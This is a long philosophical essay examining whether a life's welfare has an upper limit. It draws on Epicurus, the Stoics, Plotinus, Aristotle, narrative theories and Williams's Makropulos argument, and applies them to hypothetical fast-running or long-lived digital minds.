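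Epicurus seems to have agreed about pain. Cicero reports that Epicurus consoled people by saying that the greatest pains are short. Cicero thought this was false, because he had seen his friend Gnaeus Octavius suffer terribly, often and over a long period. Even if it were true, it would be a comfort only if a short pain were better than an equally intense long one.

David Furley makes a simpler objection, which Rosenbaum discusses at length. Sight is complete at every moment, but nobody is content to see only one thing. Even if we couldn't want a pleasure greater than a perfect one, we could still want additional perfect pleasures.

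Rosenbaum grants that it isn't irrational to want more years of pleasure, but he says it doesn't follow that we have a reason to want them, since a desire can be neither required by reason nor forbidden by it. Almost everyone would choose fifty years of complete pleasure over twenty-five, but that preference doesn't show that the longer life is preferable.

Rosenbaum is right that a preference doesn't prove anything by itself. But the Epicureans argued that pleasure is good partly because infants naturally seek it, as he admits in a note. If what we naturally want is evidence that pleasure is good, it is hard to see why it isn't also evidence that more pleasure is better. Rosenbaum thinks Epicurus could answer by distinguishing natural desires from unnatural ones and counting the desire for a longer life as unnatural. Epicurus would have to argue for that without assuming that a longer life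 wouldn't be better, since that is what he is trying to establish.

One participant in the discussion on Lucretius Today, who is sympathetic to Epicurus, reaches a view close to Furley's. He suggests that complete pleasure never becomes more complete, but that a longer pleasant life is still more desirable than a shorter one.

### Plotinus on the past

Plotinus, the third-century founder of Neoplatonism, wrote a short treatise on exactly this question. The argument of *Happiness and Extension of Time* doesn't depend on any special theory of pleasure. We can set it out in four steps:

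1. Happiness is a condition that has to be present, like being alive.
2. Past happiness no longer exists.
3. We can't get a larger amount by adding something that no longer exists to something that does.
4. So nobody is happier for having been happy longer.

Plotinus supports the first step by arguing that if happiness built up over time, each day would be better than the last just because it came later, and time would replace moral excellence as the measure of happiness. Even the gods would be happier now than they used to be, and their happiness would never be perfect.

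An additive theorist can accept most of this. On her view, a god who stays at the ceiling is equally well off at every moment, but the god's total keeps rising. There is no final total, so if perfection requires one, no immortal being has a perfect life, though she might not find that very troubling.

The second step assumes that only the present exists. Some philosophers think past times are as real as the present, just as distant places are as real as this one, so they would reject this step. But even if Plotinus is right about time, the third step has a problem.

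Plotinus himself raises the main difficulty for his view. We add past hours to present ones and call the total longer, so why can't we add past happiness to present happiness? He answers that we can count things that are over, "as we might count the dead", but that it would be absurd to treat past happiness as if it still existed and could outweigh present happiness.

But the additive view only requires us to count past happy years, which we can do even if those years no longer exist. A war that killed a thousand people killed more people than a war that killed ten, even though none of the dead still exist. Similarly, a woman who has been happy for sixty years has had more happy years than a woman who became happy this morning.

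The conclusion is true if it means only that the first woman isn't happier *now*. But lifetime welfare is like the distance the car travels in the earlier comparison, not its speed.

Plotinus considers an objection about whether three people have equal shares of happiness: one who is happy all his life, another who becomes happy only at the end, and a third who starts out happy and loses it. He replies that this strays from the question. In his view, the third person is worse off than the others because he is unhappy now, so their advantage lies in something present.

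This leaves the first two people equal, although one of them may have been miserable for seventy years. Once all three have died, none of them is in any condition. If every advantage has to be a present one, we can then no longer say that any of them was better off, even though we can still ask whose life we would rather have had.

Plotinus rejects two other ways in which the past might add to happiness. It might survive in memory, but he can't see what is so pleasant about remembering an excellent dinner from ten years ago. A longer life might also contain more good actions. Plotinus replies that a good action benefits the person who does it through her inner disposition, not through its result. A country benefits equally whether a wicked man or a sage saves it.

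### A long illness

In the sixth chapter, Plotinus considers the objection that a long period of happiness should bring more happiness than a short one, just as a long illness brings more misery. He answers that a lingering disease usually gets worse as the body weakens, and that this decline, not the passage of time, causes any increase in misery. If the patient's condition stayed the same, he would have only the trouble of the present moment.

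Rosenbaum makes the same argument about thirst, but Plotinus sees its implications more clearly. He accepts that if an illness never gets worse, the misery does not grow, however long the illness lasts.

Suppose a patient has to choose between one hour of pain and ten. The pain is equally bad at every moment of either option, it does no damage, and she will forget it as soon as it ends. She obviously has a strong reason to choose one hour, but that reason is hard to explain if only the present moment counts.

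Plotinus could apply his reply about the three people here. From the second hour to the tenth, the patient with the longer treatment is in pain and the other isn't, so there is a present difference between them at each of those times. That seems right, but it gives the additive theorist what she needs, because she only has to count the nine hours at which one patient is worse off.

Plotinus has a deeper reason for resisting. He thinks happiness belongs to the best kind of life, an activity of pure intellect that lies outside time and so can't be divided into stages. In *Plotinus Ennead I.5*, a translation with commentary, Layne (2024) emphasises Plotinus's claim that well-being belongs to the present moment. A review of the book, *Plotinus. Ennead I.5* (2024), explains that for Plotinus the happy life is the contemplative life, which is eternal.

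If happiness is outside time, it can't increase with time. But a digital mind's pleasures, friendships and proofs happen at particular times, so Plotinus would say they aren't happiness. To use his conclusion as a limit on lifetime welfare, we would also have to accept that nothing except this timeless happiness makes a life go well.

### Aristotle's white thing

Aristotle seems to agree with the others at first. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues against Plato's eternal Form of the Good. He says that being eternal wouldn't make the Form any more good, because a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day.

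But a chapter later Aristotle defines happiness as virtuous activity "in a complete life". He says that just as one swallow doesn't make a summer, one day or a short time doesn't make anyone happy. Plotinus was arguing against this tradition. The review of Layne's book says that she translates *eudaimonia* as "well-being" because Plotinus, unlike Aristotle, doesn't equate it with a life well lived.

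The two remarks are compatible because Aristotle thinks that happiness is more like a summer than a colour. An object can be white at an instant, so how long it stays white makes no difference to how white it is. But a summer is made up of many days, so no single day is a summer, however warm it is.

Aristotle's view avoids Plutarch's problem. Momentary wisdom isn't worth much on this view because a moment is too short for anyone to be happy. But happiness can require a complete life without growing in proportion to the number of years lived. A summer has to last for some time, but one that lasted a thousand years wouldn't be a thousand times as much of a summer. So Aristotle can say that someone who dies young has missed something without saying that a digital mind that lives for 80,000 years is a thousand times better off than a human who lives for 80.

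### Is happiness the right thing to measure?

The Stoics, Epicurus and Plotinus all treat happiness as a condition, like health, rather than a quantity that a person accumulates. This is a sensible way to use the word. We don't think that someone in perfect health gets healthier each year she remains so. But we also count healthy years. If one person is in perfect health for nine years and another for ninety, the second is no healthier than the first but has had ten times as much healthy life.

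So even if living longer doesn't make someone happier, it can still increase her lifetime welfare. An additive theorist can agree with nearly everything in these texts by reading "happiness" as momentary welfare. On that reading, a sage's momentary welfare stops rising once she reaches the ceiling, but her lifetime total keeps growing while she stays there.

Cato, Chrysippus and Epicurus still conflict with the additive view, because their claims are about which life to want. Cato says that lasting happiness is no more desirable than brief happiness, and Chrysippus says that it is no more worth choosing. Epicurus thinks that a wise person who dies hasn't fallen short of the best life. Plotinus may be addressing a different question, since he refuses to compare the shares of people whose lives went differently over time.

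They lack an argument from the first claim to the second. The best one available may come from Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us, because we don't exist once we are dead. If a happy woman dies today, there is no later time at which she is in a worse condition than she would otherwise have been, whereas someone who lives on in pain does have such times. So we could want to be happy *for as long as we live* without wanting to live longer in order to be happy.

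This explains why the patient should choose the shorter treatment, since she would be alive and free from pain during the other nine hours. It also gives the Epicurean a reason to look after her future happiness. But it doesn't show that a longer happy life isn't better. We can compare two whole lives without finding a moment at which the dead person is badly off, and we do this whenever we say that someone had too little time. On the additive view, death deprives a person of the happy years she would have had, even though she isn't around to miss them.

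The view also needs to deal with lives that are only partly happy. Suppose that the length of a happy period never matters, and that the length of an unhappy period doesn't either, as Plotinus's treatment of illness suggests. Then a century of happiness followed by a year of misery is no better than a year of happiness followed by a century of misery, since shortening the happy period and lengthening the unhappy one makes no difference. Even averaging welfare over time would rank the first life higher. Someone could avoid this result by counting the length of misery but not the length of happiness, though they would need a reason to treat the two differently.

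### Reasons to go on living

If duration indifference is true, a happy person has no reason to prolong her life for the sake of her own happiness. The Stoics accepted this but thought she could have other reasons. They called health, sound senses and wealth "preferred" things, which have some value although they aren't good and don't make anyone happier. Cato says that whether we should stay alive depends entirely on our share of such things. He concludes that it can be right for a sage to end her life although she is happy, and for a fool to stay alive although he is miserable.

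Separating reasons for living from happiness so completely is odd, and it brings back a value that accumulates. Cato admits that the value of health depends on how long it lasts, so a sage who stays healthy for a thousand years gets much more of that value than one who stays healthy for fifty. The Stoics can deny that this affects her happiness, because they think bodily advantages matter as little beside virtue as a drop of honey in the Aegean Sea. But anyone who thinks health is part of what makes a life go well will conclude that it contributes more to a longer healthy life.

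A happy person might also want to live on for other people's sake. In Plotinus's example of saving a country, the citizens benefit whatever the act does for the person who saves them. Similarly, a digital sage with useful skills would have a good reason to keep running, though not one related to her own welfare.

It is harder to explain why early death is bad. The ancients can say that death is bad for a child who hasn't yet become wise or free from disturbance, because it takes away her chance of happiness. But suppose she becomes completely happy at twenty. According to duration indifference, she loses no happiness that matters if she dies the next day, while an unhappy twenty-year-old who dies when she might have become happy loses a great deal. Most people would consider both deaths tragedies, and many would think the happy woman loses more.

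In a version of this objection that Rosenbaum discusses, Gisela Striker says that people mainly fear dying too soon, before they have had a complete life. She compares a death at twenty to being made to leave an opera after the first act. Rosenbaum replies that nobody can say which events would make a life complete. A career can always be more successful, and someone with grandchildren might want to meet her great-grandchildren. If completeness depends on a person's own goals instead, she could avoid a premature death just by having no goals that death could interrupt.

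Rosenbaum replaces the ideal of a complete life with "complete living", which means being fully engaged in what you are doing, without fear and without worrying about whether you will finish. You can do this at any moment, for any length of time. He admits that he has described this ideal rather than argued for it.

The ideal is attractive, but it doesn't show that an engaged person loses nothing by dying. A scientist may work best when she isn't worrying about how much time she has left, but it would still be strange to tell her that it makes no difference whether she has another day or another forty years. The vagueness of "too soon" doesn't help Rosenbaum much either, because we don't need to know when a life becomes complete to think that twenty happy years are fewer than sixty.

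### A digital sage

Suppose engineers create a digital mind that is perfectly wise, free from pain and undisturbed. They could run her for one subjective second, a century or a million years. The table shows the result on each view, assuming a speed factor of 1,000 and a ceiling on momentary welfare of 10, which she reaches immediately.

| Subjective length of her life | Clock time | Additive view | Duration indifference | Aristotle |
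|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | A thousandth of a second | 0.0000003 | Completely happy | Too short to be happy |
| A century | 36.5 days | 1,000 | Completely happy | Probably long enough |
| A million years | 1,000 years | 10,000,000 | Completely happy | Long enough |

The first row is easy to set aside for humans, because nobody becomes wise in a second. A Stoic can also say that a person who was wise for only a second can't have had the steadfast character that wisdom requires. But a digital mind could start out wise. If engineers copied a sage who had trained for fifty years, the copy would be just as steadfast from the beginning, in the way that a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If the engineers deleted her after a second, that would be their choice and wouldn't show that her wisdom was weak.

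So the Stoic has to say that a sage who lasts one second has as happy a life as one who lasts a million years. Plotinus would presumably agree, since he says that if a longer time brings no further vision, "one glance would give all". An Epicurean could agree too, if one second is enough for freedom from pain and disturbance. But a sage who lasts one second hardly has time to finish a thought, so it seems much more plausible that she has barely had a life than that she has had the best one possible.

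Plotinus's remark about vision also shows that duration indifference alone doesn't limit lifetime welfare. He says that if the sage sees more deeply as time goes on, she has benefited from the time. A mind that kept getting wiser for a million years could keep getting happier. Duration indifference limits lifetime welfare only when combined with a ceiling on how good the mind's condition can get. The Stoics and Epicureans include such a ceiling in their theories, because they think a perfect condition can't improve.

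Combined with duration indifference, a momentary ceiling limits lifetime welfare, which it couldn't do alone. No digital sage can then be better off than a perfectly happy human, whether we measure the sage's life in clock time or subjective time. But duration indifference treats a second of happiness and a million years of it as equally good, and the arguments for it mostly show only that the sage is no happier at one moment than at another.

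Aristotle's view gives a more believable answer for the sage who lasts a second. But it limits lifetime welfare only if we add that further time is worth nothing to her once she has had a complete life, and his example of the summer doesn't establish that. If the first fifty happy years are worth having because they are needed to make up a life, we still have to explain why the next fifty, which may be just as happy, lack what made each of the earlier years worth living.

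## Does a life story have a natural length?

One reason why a second fifty happy years might be worth less than the first is that the first fifty finished something. On a narrative view, a life is good partly because of its story, and stories come to an end. If a digital mind's story is over after a century, perhaps the next 80,000 years add very little to its life, or even spoil it. We can set out the argument in four steps:

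1. How much an event adds to a life depends partly on its place in the life's story.
2. A good life story reaches a point at which it is complete.
3. Whatever happens after that point adds little to the story, or makes it worse.
4. So there is a limit to how good a life can be.

Velleman's two lives with equal sums support the first step. But the limit comes from the second and third, which need separate support.

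### Lives as quests and projects

Alasdair MacIntyre comes close to accepting the second step in *After Virtue* (1981), where he describes a human life as a quest. He says that to ask what is good for me is to ask how I might best live out the unity of my life and "bring it to completion". He adds that a life as a whole succeeds or fails only as a quest does. Camp (2024), in *Stories and Selves*, quotes this passage and finds it a remarkably strong claim, since we ordinarily admire many people who never had a lifelong quest. It is also unclear what the view implies for someone who completes her quest early. If her quest is to develop a vaccine, and she succeeds at thirty and then spends forty years raising children and learning the cello, those later years still seem to make her life better.

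Connie Rosati discusses a weaker claim, which she calls the narrativity thesis, in the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010). It holds that how good a life is for someone depends, at least in part, on its narrative unity. Since this dependence may be only partial, pleasure and friendship might also add value of their own. If they do, lifetime welfare can keep growing after the story is complete.

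In *The story of a life* (2013), Rosati argues that our good must be more than an accumulation of good moments, because a life can go well at particular moments and still go badly overall. But she thinks narrativists have to show that a story contributes something that can't be explained by other good things in the life. She suggests that seeing our lives as stories supports our sense of ourselves as agents in charge of them. A mind could presumably benefit from this for as long as it had a life to direct.

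In *Meaningfulness and Time*, Kauppinen considers which life stories are good by comparing four people whose lives contain the same total momentary welfare. James is a night janitor who finds ten million dollars after a drug deal goes wrong and spends a decade enjoying it. Harry is born rich and ends up as a night janitor when his father's fraud is exposed. Maria works her way up from a poor family to become a leading scientist. Joan is born rich and founds a clinic in Africa, but soldiers destroy it, and she ends up in a dull night job. Kauppinen ranks Maria's life first, then Joan's, James's and Harry's. Joan ranks above James even though her life gets worse and his gets better, so Kauppinen concludes that the direction of a life matters much less than what the person was trying to do and how it turned out.

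On Kauppinen's view, a life is most meaningful when challenging efforts lead to lasting successes, and when earlier efforts help later ones succeed. This doesn't suggest any natural length. Maria's first breakthrough helped her make others, and with another thousand years she might have made many more. Kauppinen also argues that Che Guevara, who was killed at 39, may have had a better life than he would have had as a comfortable doctor who enjoyed himself more and died at 45. If so, a short life can be better than a longer one, but Guevara might still have gained from more time.

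Kauppinen's later work also gives reasons to doubt that a good life has to be finished. *Against Seizing the Day* (2020) describes projects that aim at a value we can realise at each moment "but never for good". Being a good friend seems to be one, since you can succeed at it today and still have to do it tomorrow. In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives* (2024), he replies to Amy Berg, agreeing with her that the best lives don't revolve around a single project. He says that good life stories contain a variety of projects that support one another.

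We can't tell from a ranking of life stories whether their value has a limit, because that depends on how much better one story is than another. In *The Narrative Calculus*, Kauppinen (2014) tries to quantify the value of a good life story, though he calls the task "potentially quixotic".

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson denies both that everyone experiences life as a story and that everyone should. He describes people he calls Episodics, who have little sense that their present self existed in the past or will exist in the future, and he thinks they can live good lives. If he is right, a digital mind could have a good life with no story to complete. A narrativist might reply that Episodics miss something valuable, but missing one good can't limit how much they get from the goods they have.

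### Sequels and series

Suppose the story of a life does matter. Camp explains that stories need endings because what an event means in a story depends on what it contributes to the ending. She thinks this is a problem for anyone who sees a life as a story, because we would have to decide what to do today without knowing what it will turn out to mean. When we read a novel, we can trust that the author included each event for a reason, but nobody has arranged our lives that way.

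A life that went on forever would have no ending to give its events meaning, but a life of 80,000 or 80 million years would have one. Even if a life story has to be finite, it has no maximum length.

To establish a limit, a narrativist must show that a complete story can't be improved by adding to it. A detective novel is complete once we know who did it, but the author can write another about the same detective. The first novel is still complete, and a reader with twelve good novels is better off than a reader with one. A long life might similarly contain a career in medicine, then a century of composing, then a century of exploration. If each of these stories takes a century and is worth 500 units, a digital mind that lives 80,000 subjective years gets 400,000 units from its stories.

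The narrativist might reply that a good life is a single story, so adding unconnected stories doesn't make it any better. But later stories that build on earlier ones, as Kauppinen recommends, can be part of one longer story. Even unconnected stories seem to be worth something to the person who lives through them. For example, a doctor who becomes a composer hasn't wasted her second career just because it has nothing to do with her first.

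Later events can also spoil what came before. A scientist who does great work until she is sixty and then fakes her results at seventy may have a worse life than if she had retired. A longer life contains more opportunities for this kind of disaster but also more opportunities to put things right, so whether the extra years make it worse depends on what happens in them rather than on their number.

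Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, imagines that your life goes exactly as it actually will until the moment you would die, but you then enter a machine that keeps you euphoric for a very long time instead. Someone who thinks this would make your life worse has to explain how pleasure at the end could destroy the value of what you did earlier, when dying would not have.

She could say instead that your time in the machine adds nothing. Greene doesn't try to refute this. He notes that Bramble's view about repeated pleasures might limit how much welfare the machine can provide, but wouldn't imply that staying in it makes your life worse.

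### The Makropulos case

The best-known argument that very long lives run out of value is about desires rather than stories. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who has taken an elixir that stops her ageing. After three hundred years she finds life unbearably dull, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

Williams explains her decision by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire is one you have only on the assumption that you will be alive. For example, wanting a dentist to treat your tooth doesn't give you a reason to go on living. A categorical desire does give you such a reason, like a desire to see your children grow up or to finish writing a novel.

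Williams also thinks that each of us has a character, which restricts what we can come to care about. Elina's trouble was that everything that could make sense to a woman of her character had already happened to her. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time, you will either satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire you now have.
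2. You will then either be intolerably bored or have new and different categorical desires.
3. If you are intolerably bored, you will have no reason to go on living.
4. If your categorical desires are completely different, you will have become someone else, at least figuratively, and you now have no reason to want that person's life.
5. So you now have no reason to want to live beyond that point.

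This argument applies to any life that lasts long enough, including finite ones. It also seems to make speed irrelevant. If a digital mind gets bored after three hundred subjective years, a speed factor of 1,000 only means that it gets bored after about 110 objective days.

Pereira and Timmerman borrow an example from Jeff McMahan to support the fourth step. You are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would also change your personality. You would hate the sports you now like, lose touch with your closest friends and work on projects that now seem bizarre to you. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

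But David Benatar points out that growing up changes us in much the same way. As a child, one of the two authors wanted to be a professional footballer and would have found it deeply weird to learn that he or she would become a philosopher. It would be absurd to conclude that the child had no reason to grow up. The treatment may seem worse mainly because it is sudden. Sophie-Grace Chappell says that the projects of a long life can overlap "like the threads in a rope", so that the things you care about never all change at once. But Marya Schechtman pointed out some years earlier that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. If you knew that you would become a political extremist, it would not be much comfort to know that the change would be gradual.

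### Is there always something left to do?

Critics such as John Martin Fischer object that Williams holds immortal lives to a higher standard than ordinary ones, since nobody thinks a human life is worthless because it is sometimes boring. Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, replies that Williams has a special kind of boredom in mind, one that is "almost perceptual in character" and is a reaction to having nothing left that you care to pursue. On this reading, immortal lives don't have to meet a higher standard. The argument needs only the claims that each categorical desire lasts for a finite time and that any one person could have only a finite number of them.

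Chappell doubts that the number of interesting possibilities is finite, because what counts as a repetition depends on how we describe it. If you climb the same mountain twice by the same route but in different weather, we could call that one type of experience or two. *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* answers on Williams's behalf. Elina has tired of falling in love by the time she refuses the elixir. She has never fallen in love with a smooth, wealthy Australian, but that difference is too trivial to matter to her. The paper concludes that we should be agnostic about whether the number is finite.

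Fischer thinks we don't need an endless supply of new experiences. Some pleasures are self-exhausting, such as reaching the top of Everest, which you may want to do only once. Others are repeatable, and Fischer never tires of a particular Bach partita or the view from the Golden Gate Bridge. He accepts that even these would become dull if he repeated them too often, but thinks he could enjoy them forever by rotating them and leaving enough time between repetitions.

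Brian Ribeiro calls this "dreadfully myopic". He thinks no earthly enjoyment could survive a billion years of repetition, which is still nothing compared with eternity. Neither he nor Fischer has lived such a life, though, and Fischer's confidence may reflect his temperament as much as his evidence. *Eternity, Boredom, and One's Part-Whole-Reality Conception* also objects that avoiding boredom takes more than good scheduling. People with severe depression often try the activities they used to love, at sensible intervals, and get nothing from them.

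A defender of Williams could say that satisfying any desire is worth less each time, and that after some number of times it is worth nothing. Pereira and Timmerman, who formulate this threshold, find it hard to see what principle could determine how fast the value falls. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think the claim is absurd for close relationships, because it implies that after a certain number of them, another would add nothing to your life.

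The threshold alone wouldn't limit lifetime welfare. As with worthwhile projects, a cap on what each desire can contribute limits the total only if the number of desires worth having is also finite. Chappell doubts that it is.

### Scarce time

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that we couldn't value anything as we do if our time weren't scarce. Immortal beings would have no concept of loss, injury or danger, he says, so they couldn't value health or safety. He doesn't think they could even make decisions, because we always make decisions in response to the limits that time imposes.

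This argument concerns lives that never end, so it gives no limit for finite ones. Time is still scarce for a mind that will stop after a million years, even if it rarely feels hurried.

Greene thinks the argument also fails for endless lives. An immortal being might care less about things further in the future. If it gave no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, it would make decisions much like someone with a thousand years left to live. Greene also cites Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and learning new skills, although they have little grasp of their own mortality.

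Greene adds that immortal beings could devote themselves to helping mortal ones, whose time is scarce. This is less effective for a fast digital mind. At a speed factor of 1,000, a human friend with fifty years left will be around for another 50,000 years of the digital mind's subjective time.

### Forgetting and starting again

In Greene's own model of a good long life, memories fade. An experience is boring when it seems repetitive, which depends on what we remember. If you have forgotten a meal at a favourite restaurant, you can enjoy the same meal again as though for the first time. Williams imagined immortals who forgot nothing, or who lost all their memories at once between stages of life. Greene suggests that they could instead remember the recent past fairly well and gradually forget the rest, as we do. They should perhaps leave a few hundred years between very similar experiences.

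He adds that immortals would benefit from not knowing too much about the future. He imagines a life in which you know you have fifty years left in your current job, but not what you will do afterwards or whether you will ever die. Believing that you might die would make time seem scarce, even if you can't.

Roy Perrett finds the idea of an endless cycle of forgetting "nauseating". He accepts that an immortal living this way wouldn't be bored, but thinks her life would be meaningless, because any goal she pursued would be either impossible to reach or already reached infinitely many times. This argument requires her to have already lived for an infinite time. A mind that has lived for 10,000 years may have reached the same goal a hundred times, which is less disturbing, though it might still see no point in reaching it again.

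Gorman, in *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, compares a person's possible pursuits to a library. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin object that there are always new books. Gorman replies that each of us has a much smaller personal library, containing only the pursuits we could come to care about. You might want to love opera for your grandmother's sake, listen to a lot of it, and still not come to care about it.

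The personal library might contain a book that never ends. Gorman's example is a painter who always wants to paint her best picture yet. However good her last one was, she can try to paint a better one, and she can keep changing her style, subject and technique.

She could also reread old books once she had forgotten them, but Gorman thinks we may remember what interested us most. Even if we did forget, the second reading might seem futile. Gorman imagines a therapist who can help you enjoy life again only with a pill that erases your memory of the things you used to enjoy. If you find this offer disturbing, you may also be disturbed to learn that you have already had, and forgotten, four earlier passions for chess. A stronger pill could make you forget that you had ever taken one, but it might interrupt your psychology so much that you wouldn't survive.

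Gorman therefore takes a middle position. Some people might be able to enjoy living forever, but whether they could depends on facts about themselves that they can learn only by living for a very long time, so nobody should be confident about her own case. Calculating expected value doesn't help either, because a 3% chance of an infinitely bad life is infinitely bad and a 97% chance of an infinitely good one is infinitely good.

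### Minds that don't get bored

Humans may have to risk boredom, but engineers could choose how easily a digital mind gets bored. Shulman and Bostrom suggest weakening boredom and the other mechanisms that make our pleasures fade. Greene's argument implies that this needn't turn the mind into someone else. We treat anxiety and depression by changing people's brains, and we don't think a patient who recovers has become a different person. To show that boredom is inevitable, Williams's defenders would have to show that a mind must get bored to remain the same person, which seems very unlikely.

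But if Williams's boredom is like a perception that nothing worthwhile is left to do, making a mind unable to feel it may only hide the problem. So it matters whether anything left is still good for the mind. A simple hedonist will say that its pleasures are, because it still enjoys them, while someone who agrees with Bramble will say that it gains nothing from them even though it enjoys them.

Gorman's reason for thinking that humans need projects as well as pleasures also doesn't apply to these minds. Gorman doubts that people could live happily forever on good meals and kisses from their spouses, as some say they would. We get bored without interesting things to do, Gorman argues, and severe boredom stops us from enjoying even good meals. A mind that couldn't become bored would keep enjoying them.

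Fading memory is just as easy to design, and engineers could choose what a mind forgets. Repeated experiences would then feel fresh, though they wouldn't be new. If only novelty counts, a mind with a fixed amount of memory can't go on gaining forever. A mind with a trillion bits has a finite number of possible states, and so a finite number of different experiences if these depend on its state. But the number of states has about 300 billion digits, so the mind wouldn't run out in any lifetime that physics allows. Adding memory would raise the number.

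Designing the right character may be harder. A mind with very broad interests from the start would have a large personal library and could enjoy it without becoming someone else. But a mind that never tired of one good might never move on to others, as David Mathers warns in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*. This needn't be a problem for hedonists, but on theories that require a balance of goods, the mind might do worse than a human. Mathers raises a similar concern about minds designed to have as much friendship or knowledge as possible, which might have very little of any other good.

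Fischer's advice about spacing suggests that engineers could make sure boredom always wears off, rather than removing it. Suppose that a mind has 1,000 favourite activities, loses interest in each after a month, and recovers its interest completely by the time it has tried the others. It would go through all of them about every 83 years, or 120 times in 10,000 years, and would have a balanced life without ever running out of things to enjoy.

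Digital minds could also get some of the evidence that Gorman thinks we lack. Engineers could copy a mind, run the copy with a speed factor of 1,000, and find out within a calendar year whether it still enjoyed life after a thousand subjective years. The experiment would be cruel if the copy turned out to be miserable. A good result would make confidence about a long life more reasonable. It wouldn't justify confidence about an endless life, because it couldn't show what would happen after a million years.

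### Bad years and fading years

The claim that extra years eventually become bad is different from the claim that they add less and less. The table shows four digital minds that each spend 300 subjective years at level 7 before their lives change.

| After the first 300 years | Total after 300 years | Total after 80,000 years | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year is at −1 | 2,100 | −77,600 | 2,100 |
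| Every year is at 0 | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Every year is at 1 | 2,100 | 81,800 | No limit |
| Each year is 1% less good than the one before | 2,100 | 2,793 | 2,793 |

The mind whose later years are at −1 is in Elina's position, and would do best to stop after 300 years. The mind whose later years are each worth 1% less than the one before always has a reason to continue, because every year is still good, but its total never exceeds 2,793. The mind at level 1 may find its life dull compared with its first three centuries, yet its total has no limit. A sceptic about enormous totals therefore has to show that the value of later years falls to zero, or gets close to it quickly enough, and not just that long lives get duller.

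Even then, the limit applies only to minds that follow the same pattern. If engineers could build a mind that stayed at level 7 for 3,000 years before it ran out of interests, its highest total would be 21,000. If a mind's pleasures faded by 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the fading years would add 6,993 units rather than 693. Williams argues that every mind will eventually run out of categorical desires, but not that there is a date by which every possible mind will have done so. Without such a date, there is no single limit on how good a life can be.

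If there were such a date, the limit would avoid one problem with the 0.99 discount, which made torture in the distant future almost harmless. Boredom makes late pleasures weaker or less worthwhile, but it doesn't make late pain matter less. People can get used to a mild ache, but it is hard to believe that agony stops being bad for someone because she has been through it many times. A digital mind that ran out of things to enjoy could therefore reach a limit on how good its life could be, but its life could still get worse without limit.

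## If each life has a limit, do digital minds still have outsized claims?

If a view limits how good any life can be, no digital mind can have a lifetime welfare above that limit, however fast it runs or however long it lasts. But digital minds might still have very strong claims against humans, because there could be a great many of them, and because the view may not limit how bad a life can be.

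For example, the levelled-off sum, 1,000 × S / (|S| + 1,000), has a limit L of 1,000. The human who lives for 80 years at level 7 has a lifetime welfare of 359, so no digital mind could have even three times as much.

### Many copies

If each life can approach L, N lives can have a total approaching N × L. A million digital minds that each live for 80 subjective years at level 7 have 359 million units in total. Because software can be copied quickly, Shulman and Bostrom think the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until hardware or some other resource ran short. Caviola and Saad asked respondents how long it would take for the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Someone who thinks no single mind could be much better off than a human could still give a short time for all four.

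The levelled-off sum makes creating many minds more attractive. Suppose we have enough hardware for 80,000 subjective years at level 7. One mind that lived all of them would have a life worth 998. A thousand minds living 80 years each would total 359,000, and 80,000 minds living one year each would total about 556,000. The early years of a life add the most, so anyone who wants the highest total should keep deleting minds and starting new ones. Shulman and Bostrom think that dying young may be a large deprivation for a mind that could have lived much longer, and may give it a strong claim to resources that would extend its life. Under the formula, the deleted mind does lose a lot, but its successors gain more.

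Not every limit has this result. If a life must last about fifty years to be complete, as Aristotle might say, minds that last a year would have little welfare, and the highest total would come from lives of moderate length.

We also have to decide whether copies are different people. In a footnote, Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If a thousand copies of one mind were a single person, L would apply to all of them together, and their 80,000 years would be worth only 998. Parfit discusses a similar case of fifty replicas of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty. He says we could describe them as fifty tokens of one person-type, but a type is an abstract thing, like a number, and can't love anyone. Presumably it can't be happy either. Each replica has her own experiences, and after a few years she will have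 memories that none of the others share, so it is hard to see why one replica's happiness should use up the limit for the rest.

A high total gives us a reason to create these minds only if it is good to create happy people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about making people happy, not making happy people. They object that a strict version of this would give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. David Mathers replies in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* that we can reject the strict version and still think that creating happy people is neutral. This dispute no longer matters once the minds exist, because each has a future that can go well or badly.

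### One existence or many lives?

Even for a single mind, it may be unclear how many lives the limit applies to. Parfit imagines people whose bodies last for ever, but whose memories, plans and character traits fade over about 500 years. He distinguishes psychological *connectedness*, which consists of direct links to a person's past, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, from psychological *continuity*, which consists of overlapping chains of these links. At the age of 10,000, one of Parfit's immortals is continuous with the person she was at 100, but has none of that person's distinctive memories, aims or traits.

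Parfit thinks both relations matter. Suppose two days from now you will remember nothing that happened before tomorrow. The chain of memories would be unbroken, but most of us would deeply regret the loss. He suggests his immortals could speak of their "past selves", as historians divide one country's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England. The speaker would choose where one self ends and the next begins.

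This is harmless as a way of talking, but it causes problems for a limit on each life's welfare. The table shows a digital mind that spends 100,000 subjective years at level 7.

| How we divide its existence | Value of each life | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One life of 100,000 years | 999 | 999 |
| 200 lives of 500 years | 778 | about 156,000 |
| 1,000 lives of 100 years | 412 | about 412,000 |

Counting a thousand lives instead of one multiplies the total by about 400, although no one's days are any better. If connections fade smoothly, there is no natural place to divide one life from the next. Parfit says that in such cases we should stop talking about successive selves and talk directly about degrees of connectedness.

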